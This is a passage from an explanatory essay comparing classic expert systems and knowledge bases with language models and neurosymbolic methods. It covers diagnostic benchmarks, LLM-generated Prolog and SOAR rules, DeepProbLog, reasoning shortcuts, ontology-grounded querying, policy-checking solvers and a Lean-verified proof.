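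DXplain also needed doctors to pick out the findings for it, which the language models did not, much as people had prepared the case summaries for MYCIN's evaluation. The doctors often disagreed about which findings were relevant. In a sample of cases, all three agreed on only 20 per cent of the findings that any of them had marked as relevant, compared with 91 per cent for findings in general. DXplain did better with all the laboratory results than with only those the doctors had selected as relevant.

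Across all versions of the input, DXplain listed the right diagnosis at least once in 27 of the 36 cases, GPT-4 in 24 and Gemini in 22. Between them, the language models listed it in six of the nine cases that DXplain missed, so the three systems together covered 33 cases, although a doctor would have had to read three lists of 25 diagnoses to benefit.

All 36 diagnoses were in DXplain's knowledge base, so the team could work out why the program had missed nine of them. For some patients with a rare disease and only vague symptoms, DXplain ranked common diseases first. The profile of one blood disorder lacked a protein that the patient had. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, DXplain counted the three-week duration of the patient's chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis. When a language model makes a mistake, there is no faulty entry that somebody can find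 and correct.

Feldman and colleagues suggest using DXplain and a language model together. Developers could ask the language model to justify a diagnosis that DXplain missed, and use the answer to find errors in the knowledge base. A doctor could also ask the language model to consider a disease that only DXplain had listed. Their preliminary work suggests that a language model can reliably extract findings from a medical record and translate them into DXplain's vocabulary, which would replace what the six doctors and two authors did by hand. The study did not test any of these combinations.

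### MAI-DxO

Language models have improved greatly since March 2024. In October 2026 *Science* published a study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts working together on a case. It decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination, then chooses tests, reviews the results and orders more if necessary, revising its hypotheses as it goes.

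Like MYCIN, MAI-DxO asks one question at a time. People designed its procedure, but its medical knowledge came from training, so no knowledge engineer had to interview specialists about 300 rare diseases.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
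| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

A version tuned to save money reached 81 per cent on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. The journal had published the complex cases, so some of them could have been in a language model's training data, a problem that Feldman and colleagues avoided. This is less likely to explain the results on the emergency cases, which came from a database of hospital admissions.

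MAI-DxO scored 83 per cent and DXplain 72 per cent (26 of 36), but on different cases and under different scoring rules. MAI-DxO had to identify the expected diagnosis, while DXplain received credit if it appeared anywhere in a list of 25. That rule was generous to DXplain, which put the right answer in its top five in only 14 cases. DXplain's narrow lead of 2024 seems unlikely to hold in a new comparison.

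The doctors in the Microsoft study were generalists working alone, and the patients were simulated, so the scores do not show that MAI-DxO would improve care. But the study tested more of a doctor's work than earlier evaluations did, because the system had to ask for the facts. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft's health unit, said, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO on emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its assessments with physicians'.

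### Asking a language model for facts

If a language model already contains so much expertise, it could perhaps write a knowledge base and so remove the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tried this with Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer answers questions by backward chaining. A Prolog fact looks like this:

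```
written_by(hamlet, william_shakespeare).
```

One program builds a knowledge base on a topic such as Plato by asking a language model for related concepts and the relations between them, in a fixed format. It turns the reply into Prolog facts, then asks the same question about each new concept, to a depth set by the user. It removes duplicates, checks the grammar, and keeps the language model's explanation of each relation as a comment beside the fact. A human expert can read the file and correct it.

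The paper mentions rules as well as facts, but the procedure produces only facts. Even a line such as implies(a, b) is a fact, despite its name, and Prolog infers nothing from it unless someone adds a rule for handling such lines.

To measure accuracy, they generated knowledge bases on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy, drew ten lines at random from each, and checked these against encyclopaedias and academic sources. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 248 of 250 lines right (99.2 per cent). Its two errors were a malformed year connected with Thomas Aquinas and a relation that referred to itself. GPT-4.1 got 249 of 250 lines right (99.6 per cent).

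These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. The topics included Plato, Kafka and the First World War, which the models' training data covered extensively. For every concept it finds, the program also adds one line declaring that the concept exists and another saying that it is related to the previous concept. Neither line is likely to be false.

A second check used only definite claims, such as birth years and authorship. The program looked up 76 of GPT-4.1's facts in Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, and confirmed 36. Most of the failures were lookup errors. For example, a search for "Hamlet" returned the 1948 film, whose author isn't Shakespeare. After reviewing the failures by hand, Garrido-Merchán and Puente counted 60 of 62 facts as correct, excluding those Wikidata did not cover. That error rate is about eight times the first check's, though both samples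 are small.

A language model can generate an estimated 25,000 facts in an hour for less than $50 at quoted prices, whereas encoding a single textbook page in Project Halo cost about $10,000. But if 0.8 per cent of the 25,000 facts are wrong, the file contains 200 unmarked errors. An expert who spent one minute checking each fact would need more than 400 hours, or about ten working weeks. The language model replaces the slow interviews of the 1980s, but an expert still has to check the facts, which is also slow, though it may be easier.

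### True facts and wrong answers

Garrido-Merchán and Puente also loaded knowledge bases on 25 further topics into a Prolog system and queried each one for any concept it contained. All of them ran without errors, which shows that the files are valid Prolog, but neither experiment tested whether a knowledge base correctly answers questions a user might ask.

The difference matters as soon as a program combines facts. Here is a small invented example, in which ":-" means "if":

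```
treats(aspirin, fever).
symptom(dengue, fever).
suitable(Drug, Illness) :- treats(Drug, Symptom), symptom(Illness, Symptom).
```

Both facts are true, and a reviewer would approve them. The rule is a reasonable heuristic, since a drug that treats a symptom often suits an illness that causes it. The program runs without errors, but it concludes that aspirin is suitable for dengue, a tropical disease that can cause dangerous bleeding, which aspirin makes worse.

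The knowledge base fails because it has no line about bleeding. Prolog normally treats anything it cannot prove as false, so it will answer no when asked whether dengue causes bleeding. An accuracy of 99 per cent means that 99 per cent of the lines are true, but it does not measure how many important truths are missing. A knowledge base containing only one fact would score 100 per cent if that fact were true. Rules also affect one another, as XCON's maintainers discovered, so a reviewer cannot tell what they will do together by reading them one at a time.

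### Rules that run, and get revised

*NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) runs the generated rules to see what happens. The rules are written for SOAR, a rule-based architecture for general problem-solving that Allen Newell and his students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1980s. In 1985 the three of them and McDermott used it to rebuild part of XCON. Few people can write SOAR rules, which have an unusual syntax and depend on one another in subtle ways.

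Yuan and colleagues used a classic puzzle. With a 3-litre jug, a 5-litre jug and a river, how can you measure out exactly 1 litre? One solution is to fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again, and pour until the large one is full, which leaves 1 litre behind. Two of the SOAR rules for such puzzles, in simplified form, are:

```
RULE 1   IF    a jug is not full
         THEN  propose filling it

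RULE 2   IF    filling that jug is the chosen move
         THEN  set its contents to its full volume
```

Other rules can state that one move is better than another, which is how a program gets a strategy.

NL2GenSym works in a loop. One language model reads the puzzle in English, together with extracts from SOAR's documentation and some example rules, and writes a complete set of rules. SOAR runs them. A second model reads the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the first one tries again. The system keeps the best rules it has found as examples for later rounds.

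The team tested it on 100 puzzles and compared it with a basic, unoptimised set of hand-written rules. They counted a run as a failure after 500,000 steps.

| Rules | Easy (25) | Medium (25) | Hard (30) | Three jugs (20) | Total solved (100) | Average steps when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 25 | 25 | 14 | 20 | 84 | 27,019 |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 23 | 23 | 16 | 86 | 14 |
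| NL2GenSym with Qwen-Max | 24 | 23 | 26 | 18 | 91 | 16 |

The shortest possible solutions average about eight steps, so the generated rules were nearly optimal when they worked, while the hand-written ones took unnecessary steps. For one hard puzzle, the seventeenth round produced rules that predicted the result of each move and rejected any that led back to an earlier position, a sensible strategy that nobody had told the system to use.

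However, the hand-written rules solved all 70 of the simpler puzzles (easy, medium and three-jug), while the generated rules failed on five to seven of them. The comparison was also uneven. The hand-written rules were basic, and a SOAR expert might well have added the rule about earlier positions. NL2GenSym started from those same rules and revised them on the puzzle it had to solve.

Most of the improvement came from the loop. Language models never succeeded when they had to write the rules in one attempt with no example. With the hand-written rules as an example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 55 puzzles and Qwen-Max 66. Removing the second model, the critic, from NL2GenSym reduced its success rate by 23 points, compared with 17 points for removing the SOAR documentation and 14 for removing the stored examples. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the loop requires a lot of computing and that the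 rules do not improve with every round.

This is a stronger test than checking single facts, because a successful set of rules has to run and reach the target. But the generated rules also define what filling and pouring do, so they could reach 1 litre by an impossible pour. The average solution was never shorter than the true minimum, which suggests that this was not common. The method also depends on a simulation that takes little compute and recognises success. SOAR can try a jug puzzle half a million times, but researchers cannot test a diagnostic rule on patients that way.

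### Drafting and extending ontologies

An ontology is harder to test by running it, because it defines concepts and does not solve problems. In *Development of Ontological Knowledge Bases by Leveraging Large Language Models*, Le, Abel and Gouspillou (2026) built one for a business that sells vehicles. It describes customers and their circumstances so that a website can recommend suitable cars. They followed an established method in which engineers, experts and users build an ontology in short cycles of design and testing, and used language models to automate much of the drafting. They report that the work went much faster and that the ontology was more consistent.

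Speed and consistency are useful, but they do not guarantee correct definitions, as SNOMED CT's definition of hand amputation showed. A language model trained on many medical texts might catch that mistake or make a similar one, and the classifier would accept the definition in both cases.

A more cautious approach is to use the language model for small jobs inside an existing ontology. Lian and Forbus (2025), in *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation*, did this with a rule-based program that translates English into formal statements. Its knowledge base uses the ontology of OpenCyc, a public version of part of Cyc, and holds more than 80,000 concepts and 700,000 facts. But the program's dictionary has gaps. To interpret "cooler" as a lower temperature, it needs an entry that links the word to the concept of temperature and the relation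 "less than".

When an entry for a comparative such as "denser" is missing, the program looks up the root, "dense", and finds that it concerns density. It then prompts a small language model, Phi-4, to judge whether density is relevant to the sentence. If Phi-4 answers yes, the program builds the new entry itself. If the root doesn't help, the program prompts Phi-4 for the opposite word and tries that. Phi-4 also rewrites awkward sentences in a simple pattern that the program can parse.

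Lian and Forbus tested the combination of a rule-based program and a language model on everyday scientific statements, such as one about gas particles slowing down as the gas cools. It was scored on whether it correctly identified the quantities involved and the direction in which each changed. The combination did significantly better than the rule-based program alone and came closer to the performance of a language model alone. They argue against replacing the program with a language model because training one to write statements in so large an ontology would take a huge number of examples, the ontology keeps changing, and people can inspect and repair the symbolic parts.

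### Checking and upkeep

These experiments suggest that language models remove much of the labour of writing knowledge down. They used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But somebody still has to test a knowledge base on realistic cases to decide whether it is good enough to use, and such cases are hard to collect. MYCIN's best evaluation used ten patients, and Feldman and colleagues relied on 36 cases that other people had written more than 20 years earlier.

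Generated knowledge also goes out of date. Garrido-Merchán and Puente mention a language model that kept generating the claim that Pope Francis was alive some two weeks after he had died, because its training data stopped earlier. A knowledge base written by that model would have contained the mistake, and replacing the model would not have removed it. Regenerating the knowledge base with a newer model would update it, but would also discard the experts' corrections unless the builders had stored them separately. Some knowledge, such as a company's plans for its next products, is not in any model's training data.

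Language models could help maintain expert systems by reading new documents and proposing changes. DXplain's error over aortic dissection shows why someone would have to test those changes. Reducing the weight that a long history of chest pain carries against that diagnosis would have helped the patient. It would also move aortic dissection up the list for every other patient whose chest has hurt for weeks, and most of them have something else.

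## Rules, ontologies and proof checkers joined to neural models

Engineers can connect a knowledge base to a neural model while the model trains, while it prepares an answer, or after it has given one.

### Learning digits from their sums

*DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a system that connects rules to a neural network during training. The system extends ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts have probabilities. A ProbLog program might state that earthquakes set off an alarm and that an earthquake has a probability of 0.2. In DeepProbLog, a neural network can supply that probability instead.

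Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, demonstrated this on pairs of images of handwritten digits. The training data gave the sum of each pair but not the digits themselves. The program needs only two lines, simplified here:

```
digit(Image, D)      a network gives a probability for each D from 0 to 9
sum(X, Y, Z)  :-  digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B.
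```

Several pairs of digits can have the same sum, so the program adds up their probabilities:

P(sum = s) = the total of p₁(a) × p₂(b) over all pairs with a + b = s

Suppose the label is 1. For the first image, the network gives 0 a probability of 0.8 and 1 a probability of 0.1. For the second, it gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. Only the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to 1, so P = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50.

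The network is trained to increase this probability by reducing the loss, −log P, which is 0.69 here. P is computed using only additions and multiplications, so its derivatives show how a small change in any of the network's outputs would affect it. An ordinary Prolog program answers only yes or no, so it provides no derivatives for adjusting the network.

In this example, reading the images as "0 then 1" accounts for 0.48 of the 0.50, or 96 per cent, and "1 then 0" accounts for the other 4 per cent. Training then treats the first image as if someone had labelled it 96 per cent a 0 and 4 per cent a 1. The network's score for 0 rises in proportion to 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16, its score for 1 falls in proportion to 0.06, and its scores for the other eight digits also fall. For the second image, the score for 1 rises in proportion to 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36, a larger change because the network was less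 sure of that digit.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a plain network that learned to choose among the 19 possible sums directly:

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |

The plain network has to learn arithmetic from a hundred combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network has to learn only ten shapes. The rule therefore helps more when there is less training data, although DeepProbLog's accuracy varied widely between runs with 300 pairs. With no further training, DeepProbLog's trained network got 93.4 per cent of sums right in a new program that adds two-digit numbers. A plain network trained on 15,000 two-digit examples got 60.9 per cent.

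Rules can also describe faults in the data. In another test, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 80 per cent of the labels with random numbers. The plain network's accuracy fell to 8.8 per cent. With an extra rule allowing for random labels, DeepProbLog still reached 73.2 per cent and correctly estimated that about 80 per cent of the labels were random.

### Why exact inference becomes expensive

At most ten pairs of single digits have the same sum, but 10,000 pairs of four-digit numbers add up to 9,999, and a network can read the eight digit images in 100 million ways.

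DeepProbLog works backward from the label to find every way of proving it, writes these proofs as one logical formula, and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications that shares repeated parts. It can store a circuit and reuse it for every example with the same label. Adding two single digits requires only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum, but adding two four-digit numbers has 19,999 possible sums, each with a larger circuit. Exact inference of this kind is intractable in the worst case because it amounts to counting the solutions of a logical formula (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*). Brachman and Levesque had found a similarly sharp rise in computational difficulty in description logics.

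A programmer can sometimes make the circuit much smaller by splitting the problem into steps. For example, a program can add long numbers one column at a time, as people do. Each column has only 200 cases, because there are 100 possible pairs of digits and the carry is either 0 or 1. But *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) notes that such a reduction is not possible in general.

Another way to save work is to keep only the few most probable proofs, as a rival system, Scallop, can do. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, measured the speed and memory use of DeepProbLog, Scallop and a third system, DomiKnowS, on the same four tasks. On single-digit sums, DeepProbLog trained slightly faster than Scallop, taking 5.8 milliseconds per example against 6.5, while DomiKnowS took 37.7. Another task, deciding whether a picture showed a red shape above a blue circle,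 required considering every pair of objects. On that task, DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds, DomiKnowS 81 and Scallop 13.

Sinha and colleagues also found all three awkward to use. With DeepProbLog, for example, programmers had to write their own code to turn raw data into logical queries. The expert-system shells of the 1980s had a similar problem with company databases.

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing all the proofs. It fixes one digit at a time, and a separate program, the oracle, checks whether the label is already certain or impossible. Suppose two two-digit numbers should add up to 63. If the last digits are 8 and 4, the sum ends in 2, so the method discards all 100 combinations of first digits. Only 10 of the 100 pairs of last digits pass this test. The method can also stop early and report limits on the answer. If it has confirmed 0.48 of the probability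 and ruled out 0.45, the true value lies between 0.48 and 0.55.

They compared accuracy on sums of longer numbers. A-NeSI, included in the table, trains another neural network to predict the result of the reasoning:

| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 91.0% | out of time | out of time | out of time |
| DPNL, exact | 91.0% | 87.4% | 83.2% | out of time |
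| DPNL, stopped early | 91.2% | 86.4% | 82.7% | 72.3% |
| A-NeSI | 89.5% | 77.1% | 65.8% | 70.2% |

Exact DPNL needed 0.03 seconds of reasoning per example for two digits, 0.48 for three and 6.1 for four, so each extra digit made it 13 to 16 times slower. The oracle delayed this growth in reasoning time but did not prevent it. A-NeSI can also be more accurate than the table shows, as it reached 92.6 per cent on four digits in an earlier study with much longer training. At eight digits, DPNL's accuracy varied widely between runs, and A-NeSI was more than 50 times faster.

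Exact reasoning isn't always worth the extra computing time. Valentin and colleagues also tested a task in which a neural network describes a leaf's edge, shape and texture, and a decision tree uses that description to name the plant. There are only 120 possible combinations of these features. Exact DPNL named 80.8 per cent of the plants correctly. A simple method that samples guesses and rewards the ones that lead to the right plant got 79.6 per cent in less time.

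Some of the fall in accuracy on longer numbers comes from reading mistakes, which no reasoning method can remove. In the DeepLog study, an exact method got 97.9 per cent of single-digit sums right. If mistakes are independent, sums of four-digit numbers, which contain four pairs of digits, should be right 0.979⁴ = 91.9 per cent of the time, close to the measured 91.8 per cent.

The same study compared building a rule into the model, as DeepProbLog does, with adding a penalty to the loss when the model breaks the rule. The task was to decide from images of digits whether a 4×4 sudoku was valid. On a scale where guessing scores about 50, the model with the built-in rule scored 99.7, and the model with the penalty scored 52.7, the same as a plain network. The researchers had not tuned the penalty's weight, and they presented the results more to demonstrate their software than to judge the two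 approaches.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can satisfy every rule and give accurate answers even though its symbols do not mean what their names suggest. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

In one of their examples, the digit network has only two training examples. Images of a 4 and a 5 are labelled with their sum, 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 are labelled 5. The network could learn the right digits, but it could also learn to read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, which gives 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten pairs of readings fit the first sum and six fit the second, so 60 combinations fit both, and 59 of them are wrong.

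More varied data can remove the ambiguity. If the training set also contains two 4s with the label 8, the network has to read 4 as 4, and therefore 5 as 5. If every digit appears in such a pair, only the correct reading fits the data, which helps to explain why DeepProbLog learned the digits correctly from thousands of random pairs. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries like these. Where the examples fall into groups that share no digits, as the two sums do here, the network can misread each group independently.

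For some rules, though, no amount of data is enough. Consider a self-driving car with this rule:

```
stop  ↔  pedestrian ∨ red light
```

Here ∨ means "or". A network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light, and every red light as a pedestrian, still stops in exactly the right cases. The two errors cancel out in every scene, so even a training set with all combinations of pedestrians and lights cannot reveal them.

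The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with different rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance with a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there were pedestrians in the road. It would also give false explanations, reporting that it had stopped for a red light when there was only a person in the road. Its chain of rules is as readable as the ones MYCIN's WHY command displayed, but it starts from a fact that the network got wrong, whereas MYCIN relied on facts entered by a doctor.

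*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a simpler shortcut, in which a network satisfies "if P then Q" by always denying P, so the rule never applies. The penalty for flying penguins in the first section, λ × p(penguin) × p(can fly), allows this shortcut. A network with few labelled pictures can bring the penalty close to zero by never recognising a penguin.

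Manhaeve and colleagues saw something similar in 2019. They gave DeepProbLog unlabelled sets of three digit images, in which the third digit was the sum of the first two. The network soon read every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 is valid arithmetic. They fixed this by adding a term to the loss that penalised the network for using only a few digits. With a low weight on this term the network still collapsed, with a medium weight it sometimes learned the digits, and with a high weight it learned them every time.

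A few direct labels may be the simplest fix. In another of their experiments, each picture showed two coins, and the label stated only whether they showed the same side. With these labels alone, 11 per cent of runs learned heads and tails as people use the words, 33 per cent learned a consistent but different scheme, such as calling heads tails, and 56 per cent learned neither. When the researchers also labelled one coin in each of ten pictures, 92 per cent of runs learned the usual meanings.

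Labels like these are also needed for testing. Accuracy on the final answer is the same with or without a shortcut, so a tester has to check some of the intermediate concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) lists four things that determine whether shortcuts exist: the rules, the data, the loss and the design of the network. A designer can sometimes count the possible shortcuts before training, as in the example with 60 readings. The confusion does no harm if the car only ever has to stop or go, but it matters when people want to reuse the concepts or trust the explanations.

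### Ontologies as a source of facts

A developer who uses a finished language model usually can't retrain it, but can add facts to its input. In ordinary retrieval, a search program finds the passages in a document collection that are closest in meaning to the question and passes them to the model. Ontology-grounded retrieval selects facts by following the concepts and relations defined in an ontology.

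Confalonieri and Guizzardi, in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explanations for Neuro-symbolic AI*, give a small university ontology that shows the difference:

```
Researcher  ⊑  Person with a PhD
Professor   ⊑  Researcher with a tenured position
Mike is a professor.   Bob is a researcher.   Mike supervises Bob.
```

Suppose someone asks whether Bob's supervisor has a PhD. A text search may find a page that calls Mike a professor and never mentions his degree. A program that uses the ontology follows the link from Bob to Mike, deduces that Mike has a PhD because professors are researchers and researchers have PhDs, and gives the model that conclusion with the steps behind it. SNOMED CT's hierarchy helps searches of hospital records in the same way.

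The best-known controlled test of the idea is *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs on Large Language Model's Accuracy for Question Answering on Enterprise SQL Databases* (2023), by Juan Sequeda, Dean Allemang and Bryon Jacob. They took a standard database design for the insurance industry and wrote 43 questions that a business might ask. GPT-4 answered each question in two ways. In one, it received the definitions of the database tables and wrote a query in SQL. In the other, it received an ontology of the same data, with concepts such as policy, claim and agent, and wrote a query over a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things.

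GPT-4 answered 16.7 per cent of the questions correctly from the tables and 54.2 per cent with the ontology. When questions needed five or more tables, it answered none correctly in SQL but more than a third correctly with the ontology.

A database query to find the agent who sold the policy behind a claim may have to go through several intermediate tables, matching the right code numbers each time. The ontology states directly that a claim is against a policy and that an agent sold the policy. Someone worked out the chain of tables in advance and wrote it down once.

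In a 2024 follow-up paper, *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, Allemang and Sequeda also used the ontology to check the queries. If the ontology states that agents sell policies, a query for the agent who sold a claim must be wrong. A program detects the error without running the query and sends an explanation to the language model, which repairs the query. Accuracy rose to about 73 per cent. The system declined to answer another 8 per cent of the questions, which left about 20 per cent wrong.

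These gains are large, but the researchers worked for data.world, a company that sold knowledge-graph software. The studies used one database and a model from 2023, and newer models write much better queries. The SQL condition also lacked a plain-English guide to the tables, so the results don't show whether a formal ontology helps more than any other clear explanation of the data.

### Ontologies for company agents

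Businesses have since become interested in ontologies again because they want AI agents that carry out tasks across several company systems. Sales and accounting may define "customer" differently, and an agent that works with both needs to know which definition applies. Gruber gave much the same reason in 1993 for sharing definitions between programs.

Palantir has long sold a software layer called the Ontology, which describes a company's aircraft, orders or patients as objects with properties, links and permitted actions. Microsoft announced an ontology for its Fabric data platform in November 2025. By 2026 many sellers of data software were saying that agents needed such a layer to be reliable.

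Most of these products make little use of description logic. Their object types, with properties and attached actions, resemble frames with slots and procedures, and a program usually cannot deduce from them which concepts include others. A product described as an "ontology" may therefore lack the consistency checks that SNOMED CT's editors rely on.

Vendors claim much more than researchers have measured. Sequeda and colleagues tested whether a model answered questions about a database correctly. Vendors promise that agents will understand the business and act on that understanding, which involves choosing actions, recovering from errors and stopping at the right time. A fair test would give the same agent the same tasks with the ontology, without it, and with an ordinary written guide to the company's data instead. It would also have to count the cost of keeping the ontology current, since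 a company that changes its products and departments every year would face a milder version of XCON's maintenance problem.

### Checking the answer against rules

A language model may not use a fact it is given. Checking its answer afterward can catch this failure, and Lenat and Marcus proposed using Cyc for such checks. Amazon sells a narrower version called Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025. A company uploads a policy document, and a language model turns it into logical rules, which a person can review. When a chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the question and answer into the same logic, and a solver tests them against the rules.

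Consider an invented policy under which employees may take parental leave if, and only if, they work full time and have at least 12 months' service:

```
leave  ↔  full_time ∧ months ≥ 12
```

Here ∧ means "and". A chatbot tells an employee, "Yes, you can take leave." The solver looks for a situation that fits the policy and the employee's stated facts but makes the answer false. If none exists, the answer is valid. This is the same method that description-logic programs use to test subsumption. The result depends on what the employee has mentioned:

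| Employee's stated facts | Result |
|---|---|
| Full time, 18 months' service | Valid: no counterexample exists |
| 18 months' service | Depends on whether the employee works full time |
| Full time, 8 months' service | Invalid: the answer contradicts the policy |

In the middle case, the chatbot can ask the question it should have asked at the start. A solver is good at detecting that the answer depended on an unstated assumption, which is easy to miss in a fluent paragraph.

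The solver's logic is exact, but language models translate both the policy and the conversation. A policy might read, "Full-time employees with 12 months' service may take leave." Most people would take this to exclude everyone else. A literal translation runs in one direction only:

```
full_time ∧ months ≥ 12  →  leave
```

Under this rule, nothing prevents someone with eight months' service from taking leave, so the solver no longer rejects the wrong answer. Hayes had found the same ambiguity in frames, which are written the same way whether their conditions are only necessary or also sufficient. Errors can also occur in translating the conversation. If the model records "a year and a half" as 1.5 in the variable for months, the solver will reject a correct answer even though its logic is valid.

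Amazon advertises up to 99 per cent verification accuracy. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), Bayless and colleagues at the company describe a system that reduces translation errors by translating the same text several times independently and using a solver to check whether the translations are logically equivalent. If they are not, the system reports the ambiguity instead of a verdict. Bayless and colleagues report soundness above 99 per cent, meaning that the system almost never certifies a statement that does not follow from the policy.

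Soundness doesn't measure how many correct answers the system fails to certify. A checker that approved only one answer in ten, and was always right about those, would be sound but of little use to a call centre. Repeated translation also protects poorly against a misreading that all the translations share, such as the one-way reading of the leave policy. The solver can check only what the rules mention, so if the chatbot adds that the leave is paid and the policy has no variable for pay, that claim goes unchecked.

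Other systems have the solver produce the answer. In Logic-LM (Pan et al., 2023), a language model translates a logic puzzle into formulas and a solver works out the solution. If an error in the formulas stops the solver, the error message goes back to the model for another attempt. A formula that runs but misstates the puzzle produces no error message. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, recommend such systems as a defence against invented answers. Sinha and colleagues warn that the language model can also invent things while translating, so the translation needs its own check.

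### Why proofs are different

In mathematics a checker can be far more powerful. Belle and Marcus count Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which combine language models with symbolic programs, among the successes of neurosymbolic AI. They also call language models' reasoning about mathematical truths "brittle and unreliable", but a famous proof found with a language model later that year is strong evidence against that view.

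On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, the checking language that AlphaProof uses, so a computer could check every step without a person having to read them all.

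The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reported in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) that further computer checks had confirmed the original proof and a version of only 76,000 lines that had appeared on 25 November.

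Lean can do this because its rules define completely what counts as a proof. Whether a line follows from earlier lines and the axioms doesn't depend on any fact about the outside world. The leave policy, by contrast, may omit an exception that everyone in the personnel office knows, or conflict with a new law. For the same reason, proposals to prove that AI systems are safe need an accurate model of the world as well as a proof checker.

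Lean also leaves very little to translate. The author writes the proof in Lean's own language, so no model has to guess what an English sentence meant. People still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted, but the statement is short even when the proof is enormous. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, has included a statement of the Riemann hypothesis for years. In words, it reads roughly as follows:

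```
for every complex number s:
   if   zeta(s) = 0
   and  s is not one of −2, −4, −6, ...
   and  s is not 1
   then the real part of s is 1/2
```

A mathematician can check these lines, and the definition of the zeta function they use, in an afternoon. Lean can also list every axiom that a proof depends on, which reveals any hidden assumption, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

If the definition of zeta were wrong, Lean would accept a valid proof of a different theorem, much as SNOMED CT's classifier classed amputating a finger as amputating a hand. Mathematicians have tested Mathlib's definition more than most company policies have been tested, by using it to prove many known facts about zeta. If the definition were faulty, some of those proofs would probably have failed.

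## Symbolic structure found inside neural networks

Researchers have also looked for symbols that a network develops by itself as it learns from examples. A formula describing such symbols would be an explicit approximation of part of what the network has learned.

### The dispute of 1988

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the mind. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. A symbolic system has it by design, because it builds both sentences from the same words with the same rule, but nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees it. They thought a network could behave like a symbol system only by implementing one internally.

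Other researchers thought the success of networks would let psychologists drop symbols from their theories. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who worked on networks, took a position in between, also in 1988. He proposed that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice only approximate them. A symbolic account of a network would then be useful but slightly inaccurate, as the ideal gas law is for real gases.

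*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Some critics built specialised networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had thought possible. Others pointed out that people are less systematic than the argument assumes. Better network designs did not settle the debate, because networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise systematically.

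Language models have done much better. About 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. But fluent output doesn't show what happens inside the model, which was part of the dispute.

### Slots and fillers as numbers

A network represents a word or a sentence as a vector, a list of numbers. Many researchers assume that the vector for a whole is roughly the sum of the vectors for its parts. Take these invented vectors for three words:

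```
cats = (1, 2)     chase = (4, 0)     dogs = (3, 1)
```

The sums for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" are both (8, 3), so a network that stored only the sum would lose the information about who is chasing whom. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network has to bind each word to its position.

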